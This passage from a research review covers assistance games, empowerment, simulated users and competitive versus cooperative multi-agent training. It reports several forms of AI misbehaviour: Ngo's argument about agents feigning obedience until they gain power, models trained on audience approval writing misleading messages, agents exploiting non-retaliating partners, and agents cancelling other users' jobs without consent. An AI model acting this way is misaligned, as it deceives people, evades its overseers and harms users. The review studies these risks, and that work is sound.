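| Imitation-trained | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it built the walls too high, for example, a person removed one of the extra blocks and it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an agent can infer a detailed goal from what a person does. However, the imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded games of human assistance, and more recordings might have narrowed the gap. Every participant also had a complete blueprint that never changed, whereas people who ask for help with a house or an essay often haven't decided what they want.

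### Empowerment: helping without guessing the goal

Another approach is to increase what the person is able to do, whatever their goal may be. Empowerment measures how much influence someone's actions have on what happens next. The classical definition, from 2005, is

max I(aⁿ; sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ)

where aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, sₜ₊ₙ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the actions tells you about the later state. Suppose Ana is in a corridor and can try one of four doors. If all the doors are locked, she stays in the corridor whatever she does, and her empowerment is 0. If an assistant unlocks them all, her choice determines which of four rooms she enters, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

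*AvE* (2020) added an estimate of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. It made the estimate by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the results varied, which is difficult in complicated environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of the actions that the person actually tends to take:

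E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here s⁺ is a state at a random future time. A network learns to estimate the mutual information from recorded play, and the assistant is trained to increase it.

The researchers tested this in Overcooked, using a model trained to imitate human players in place of a person. The assistants had no information that soup earned points. The table shows average scores.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
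|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, but the random assistant came second in two of them, so the other methods were a low standard for comparison. In one game, the new assistant followed the cook's lead instead of making a soup as quickly as possible. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full.

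*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Its method, Empower, teaches the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. Given the start of a program, Empower finds the longest continuation whose probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. For example, the threshold might be 50%, and the next four pieces of code might have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of 77%, but adding the fourth reduces this to 23%, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

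The reasoning is that a predictable choice can't have much influence in this sense. But a choice can also be hard to predict and have little influence, as when the name of a variable makes no difference to what the program does. Empower can therefore stop at a decision the programmer would have been happy to leave to the assistant.

Eighteen people worked on a programming problem with Empower and with an untrained version of the same model that was limited to short suggestions. They did not know which was which.

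| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

78% of participants said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Based on the study's figures, they accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with 21 from the untrained model, so they seem to have liked it for interrupting less rather than for contributing more. The study doesn't show that they solved the problem faster with Empower, or that empowerment training works better than other ways of making an assistant more selective.

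The main objection to empowerment is that having more options does not always mean getting more of what you want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which will leave them fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant should not discourage them. Similarly, if Ana wants only the second room, an assistant that unlocks all four doors before letting her through scores higher on empowerment but wastes her time.

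Effective empowerment doesn't fully solve this. If Ana tries the four unlocked doors equally often, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. If she tries the second door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it falls to about 0.24 bits, even though she can still go anywhere and nearly always gets what she wants. The 2024 paper proves that high effective empowerment guarantees some reward for the person on average, but only over the long run and if their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Because this average covers every possible goal, we can infer little from it about a person with one particular goal.

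Empowering one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied 106 simulated layouts in which empowering a user reduced a bystander's empowerment. Training the assistant to empower both people increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts but lowered the user's reward across the whole set.

Other researchers have proposed different measures. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures power by the range of possible goals a person could achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the classical definition ignores people's limited rationality and does not specify how to weigh one person's power against another's. These measures still don't take into account what the person wants, so they are better suited to preserving someone's freedom of choice than to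 carrying out a request.

### Language models trained with simulated users

Chatbots have the same problem as the assistant in the soup example. Developers usually train them on ratings of single replies, so a complete answer based on a guess can score higher than a useful question. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest turning a whole conversation into an assistance game in which a language model plays a user with a hidden task.

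Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had already done much of this. Their reward for a reply m is the expected quality of the conversation that follows, given the user's goal g:

E[ R\*(history, m, future turns | g) ]

R\* combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for the amount of text. Another language model plays the user for the next few turns so that R\* can be estimated. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one that also removes common words, which the user did not want. The trained model first asks what kind of splitting the user needs. The original model's reply scores higher when rated on its own, but the question scores higher when the simulated turns that follow are included.

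Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on clear and ambiguous questions. After training, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it also asked for unnecessary clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

The researchers then had 201 people write a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model instructed to ask questions, so the improvement came from more than just asking questions. Users said the instructed model asked the same things over and over, though one CollabLLM user also complained that it had asked for information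 they had already given.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) later found that such gains depend on who plays the user. The researchers trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to chatbots. The researchers then swapped the simulators, much like a cross-play test, and language models scored the conversations out of 100.

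| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-playing model | Score with the model trained on real users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Model trained on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model did very well with that model but much worse with the more realistic partner. The assistant trained with the more realistic partner did well with both.

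Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people for writing tasks like those in the CollabLLM study. At each turn, participants chose the better of two assistants' replies. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model over the original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the realistic simulator over the original 58.1% of the time, and over the role-play-trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

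This does not directly contradict Wu and colleagues' result, because the studies used different models and rewards, and people who compare replies one turn at a time may undervalue a question that helps later. But it means that an assistant doing better with a role-playing model is poor evidence that it will do better with people.

Language models that play users are often too easy to help. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave all their information early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, compared with 92.7 for separate groups of people.

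Training on real conversations did not solve this problem. UserLM-8B, which learned from the same collection of chats as Suh and colleagues' simulator, scored only 62.0. It may have learned how people talk to chatbots in general, but not how they pursue a refund. Or the index may not measure what makes a simulator a good training partner. Nobody has tested these explanations by training assistants for these customer-service tasks with each simulator and then trying the assistants with people.

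Researchers are also trying to improve the simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains them to rate the assistant after every turn from the user's point of view. Making simulators less helpful isn't enough. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studied simulated users who leave out information the assistant needs. None of the training schedules it compared served these users better than training with more forthcoming users did. In Overcooked, practice with unskilled partners had helped agents considerably, but those agents always knew their goal was to make soup.

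## 2017 to 2026: whether competition teaches agents not to cooperate

An assistance game gives the assistant the same reward as the person, so the assistant always benefits from helping. Agents trained in competition usually have rewards of their own, and an agent that can coordinate with a partner may get more reward by exploiting them. In the Coins study by McKee and colleagues, the selfish agents could have left the other player's coins alone, but they got more reward by taking them. The worry is that competitive training turns this kind of behaviour into a habit that an agent keeps when it works with people.

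### Why separate learners end up defecting

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here come from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026).

| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
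| Ana: defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben cooperates with probability p, Ana's average rewards are:

Cooperate: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Defect: 2p

Defecting earns exactly 1 more, whatever p is. Ana and Ben therefore both learn to defect and get 0 each, although they could have had 1 each. This happens because each treats the other as part of the environment, and neither has to be hostile. This choice never arises in a zero-sum game, because no outcome is better for both sides than another.

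Repeating the game changes the incentives. Suppose Ben copies Ana's previous move. If Ana defects once, she earns 2 instead of 1, but in the next round she cooperates while he defects, and she earns −1 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium. But agents that learn separately often fail to reach it. At the start of training, Ben doesn't yet copy Ana's moves, so Ana earns more by defecting. Once both always defect, a player who cooperates alone loses 1.

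*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) moved the problem into simple video games, where cooperating means playing a certain way over time rather than making a single choice. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player who is hit twice is removed from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

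The agents learned separately for 40 million steps. They fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. The researchers then paired peaceful and aggressive agents in every combination and put the average scores in a table like the one above. Most of the tables that showed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

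In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks are better at learning difficult behavior. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Whether more capable agents cooperate more therefore depends on the game. These early experiments used very small networks and no human players, but they showed that agents can learn to attack each other even when attacking itself earns no reward.

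### Goals left over from training

An agent in Gathering fires because this brings it more apples, and it might not be aggressive anywhere else. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in four steps that a much more capable agent could carry such goals into its later work.

1. Agents that compete and cooperate keep setting each other harder problems. Training many of them in a rich simulated world could therefore produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive skills like those of people.
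2. The reward would not directly measure the most important things they learn. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might learn to form coalitions or work out the physics of their world.
3. They might also acquire goals that were useful in almost every situation, such as amassing resources.
4. A short final round of training on real work probably wouldn't remove goals that the earlier training had reinforced for so long.

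If developers gave such an agent its final training as the chief executive of a company, it might lose its desire for resources, or it might conclude that the best way to get them is to feign obedience until it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive in both cases. Ngo thought it was more likely to feign obedience, because that takes only one extra inference, while losing the desire would mean undoing a long period of training.

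Ngo proposed putting human instructions into the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that the agents can't earn the reward by pursuing their own goals. The agents could even be told to do things that people would not want in real life, since the purpose is to teach obedience itself.

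Commenters on the essay found several ways this could go wrong. If a program rewards agents for jumping on command and measures how long they are off the ground, they may learn to leap off cliffs or climb trees. Agents might obey only because disobedience gets them killed in the simulation, and stop once they leave it. And if every agent obeys a voice from the sky, one of them can imitate it by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others would then learn to distrust any instruction that isn't in exactly the usual format.

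Another commenter used the example of the chief executive to argue against the proposal, saying that an agent that already wants resources could learn to obey merely as a way to get them. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that starting to teach obedience a fifth of the way through training, rather than at the very end, would help. The instructions could also directly oppose the agent's early goals, which is much harder to arrange in a chief executive's job.

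In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo listed the claim that multi-agent training is one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI, because competition among humans plausibly drove the evolution of deception, manipulation and the desire for power. One commenter replied that honesty evolved among humans too. Another doubted that this would protect people from AI systems, arguing that honesty evolved where it benefited a group and altruism spread among relatives who shared genes, but that neither pressure would act between an AI system and a person.

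Ngo did not endorse all eight claims, and called the proposed techniques in *Shaping safer goals* speculative brainstorming. The argument relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution. Today's language models did not develop the way it describes, since they learned mostly from human text before any competitive training. Experiments can still test parts of the argument, including whether competing with many others must make agents less cooperative.

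### How mutual extortion led to cooperation

Weis and colleagues, at Google, found that competition with a wide enough range of opponents can teach agents to cooperate. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per game, using a small network with memory of earlier rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had its own random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the play what kind of opponent they faced.

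The researchers tried two learning methods. The first was A2C, a standard algorithm. In the second, a network learns to predict the whole game, including the agent's own actions. The agent simulates 15 rounds ahead to estimate the value of each action, then chooses with the same formula as the Diplomacy agents, except that the network's predictions of the agent's own actions replace the model of human play. The network then trains on the new games, and the cycle repeats.

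With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then removed one feature of the training at a time. Agents ended up defecting against each other if they trained only with another learner, or if they trained with the full mixture but received information about their opponent at the start of each game. Cooperation apparently depended on agents having to identify their opponent from its moves.

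To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps.

1. **Adaptation:** An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise each one during the game and switch to a best response.
2. **Extortion:** The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to play so that the frozen one's best option was to cooperate on unfair terms.
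3. **Cooperation:** Two of these extortioners then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, first within a game and then, as their networks changed, from one game to the next.

In a made-up example of extortion, the extortioner always defects after its opponent defects and cooperates 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates. In the long run, the two players earn the following rewards per round.

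| Opponent's play | Opponent earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Always cooperates | 0.2 | 1.4 |

An opponent that adapts to an extortioner will learn to cooperate every time, because doing so earns it 0.2, the most it can get, even though the extortioner earns seven times as much. The extortioner cannot push an opponent that never adapts into cooperating. This may be why telling agents who they were facing prevented cooperation, since they no longer had to adapt during the game.

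Weis and colleagues showed this only for one game with two moves. When A2C agents went through the steps separately, some pairs of extortioners started to cooperate but then fell back into mutual defection. The researchers suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way because they also adapt to what they have just read, but the experiments included neither language models nor people.

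The cooperation was also conditional. Defecting against someone who always cooperates earns 2 per round instead of 1, and the agents often defected once they recognised a fixed strategy that would not retaliate. An agent trained this way might exploit a person who trusts it, even if it cooperates with people who retaliate.

### Language models that learn by winning

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Each model wrote out its reasoning before every move. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

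Some player positions have an advantage, such as going first in tic-tac-toe. The program therefore tracked the average result for each position in each game and trained the model on the actual result minus that average. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning.

The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table shows average scores out of 100.

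| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three models had learned little beyond predicting text, and they improved by 8 to 10.5 points. The last two had already received further training and gained 2 points or less. Self-play also worked better than practice against a fixed opponent, which the models learned to exploit.

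The results support Ngo's point that training can teach things its reward doesn't measure, since nobody rewarded these models for mathematics. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models became less cooperative, and no people took part. The trained model won 84.0% of games of Truth and Deception, which it had not practised, compared with 49.6% before training. The ordinary instruction-trained version won 75.5%, so much of the improvement may come from following the rules properly. Skill at a game that calls for deception also doesn't mean a model will deceive people outside the game.

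In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured deception. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social-media posts about news articles.

1. The model reads the facts and writes two different messages.
2. A second language model plays 20 people with different biographies, who comment on the messages and choose the one they prefer.
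3. The first model trains to make the majority's choice more probable. In one version of the method, it also learns to predict the audience's comments.

For each task, another language model then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows the results for the version that learned from comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 percentage points.

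| Task | Model | Gain in percentage points | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

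Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou report the largest rise in misleading messages as 188.6%, or about three more misleading posts in every hundred. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased.

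Some effects depended on how the audience was simulated. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

Real people judged only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). These comparisons confirm that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but they don't measure how many buyers the false claims would have misled.

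### Rivalry or the choice of reward?

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but the training involved little rivalry. The same model wrote both messages and learned from whichever one the audience preferred, with no opponent to react to. A seller with no competitors would have the same incentive to exaggerate if its reward depended on how much customers liked the pitch. In *SPIRAL*, the models had opponents, but the game's rules determined the winner, so misleading an opponent could help only as a move within the game, such as a bluff in poker.

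The reward therefore seems the more likely cause. To test this, researchers could train four copies of a model. Two would earn a rating for each message, and two would earn a reward for beating a rival's message. Within each pair, one copy would face an audience that can check the facts and the other an audience that cannot. If deception increased whenever the audience could not check, with or without a rival, the reward would be the cause. *CollabLLM* also trained a model with simulated users, but the reward included success at the user's task.

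Rivalry between companies may still matter, because those competing for customers, votes or attention have a reason to choose rewards like these, and much of the harm falls on the public. This is El and Zou's wider concern, and it would apply even if models never trained against each other.

### Cooperation carried from one game to another

If a small amount of training can make a model more deceptive, it may also make one more cooperative. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five language-model agents. In each of ten rounds, the members of each team speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Both teams gain 3 if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds multiply these payoffs by 3, 5 and 10 to make betrayal more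 tempting.

The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games with instructions to argue for cooperation. They kept the examples that appealed to the common good, removed those that called for retaliation, and trained Qwen3-14B to imitate what remained, with no reward for winning. They then put trained agents into teams with untrained copies of the same model, in versions of the game with new stories. In some games, they let the trained agents announce their votes but not argue for them.

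| Trained agents in the team | Team cooperated | Team cooperated with trained agents muted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

One trained agent had only one of five votes, so most of its effect came from persuading others. Persuasion could also reduce cooperation, which fell from 62% to 13% when the researchers trained an agent to argue for defection and put it in a team of Llama models.

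The training also carried over to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and have to trade with their neighbours. An agent can agree to a trade and then break its promise. The researchers told every agent to exploit the others. In a population of only trained agents, 91.5% of attempted trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% among untrained agents. The trained agents were also much less likely to starve.

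This comparison shows that the cooperative tendency carried over to another game, but not that it spread from one agent to another. In a separate test with neutral instructions, trades between two untrained agents succeeded 38.2% of the time when half the population was trained, compared with 34.8% when no agents were trained. Agents in Sugarscape meet in pairs, so a persuasive agent reaches fewer others than it would in a team discussion.

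The results suggest that a modest amount of training can change how a model behaves across several games. They don't test Ngo's fear that long competitive training would make selfish goals hard to remove, because the original model hadn't been trained that way. The trained agents are also willing to cooperate whatever the other side does, which could make them easy to exploit. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the agents' pressure on each other led to cooperation. Hsing and colleagues' experiments included no people, who might be harder to persuade or might take advantage of an agent that never retaliates.

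### One agent per person

Even an agent that faithfully serves its user can make things worse for everyone if other people's agents want the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving a whole group with teams in which each user had their own agent. The researchers ran 77 scenarios with existing language models, without further training. They simulated the users by supplying their requests in advance.

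The scenarios involved four kinds of shared resource: a computing budget, a queue for adding changes to shared software, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. The table compares the two arrangements for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Agents in the teams could message each other.

| Task and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
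|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with information spread over several calls: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

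Selfishness explains only part of this. A coordinator sees every request, while separate agents have to exchange information and agree on priorities. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not yet reached its working context.

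In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, so a group's total can be high even when one of its members was harmed.

Changes to the instructions or software often helped. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to use information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. A coordinator without these instructions reached 84.3%. In the group orders, the researchers reran games that had failed. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the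 Opus 5 reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5% when nothing was changed.

These agents could improve without a change in their goals, which means much of the original problem was poor coordination. Adding people could make coordination easier or harder. A user who noticed that someone else's agent had cancelled their job could complain or negotiate, but could also tell their own agent to do the same.
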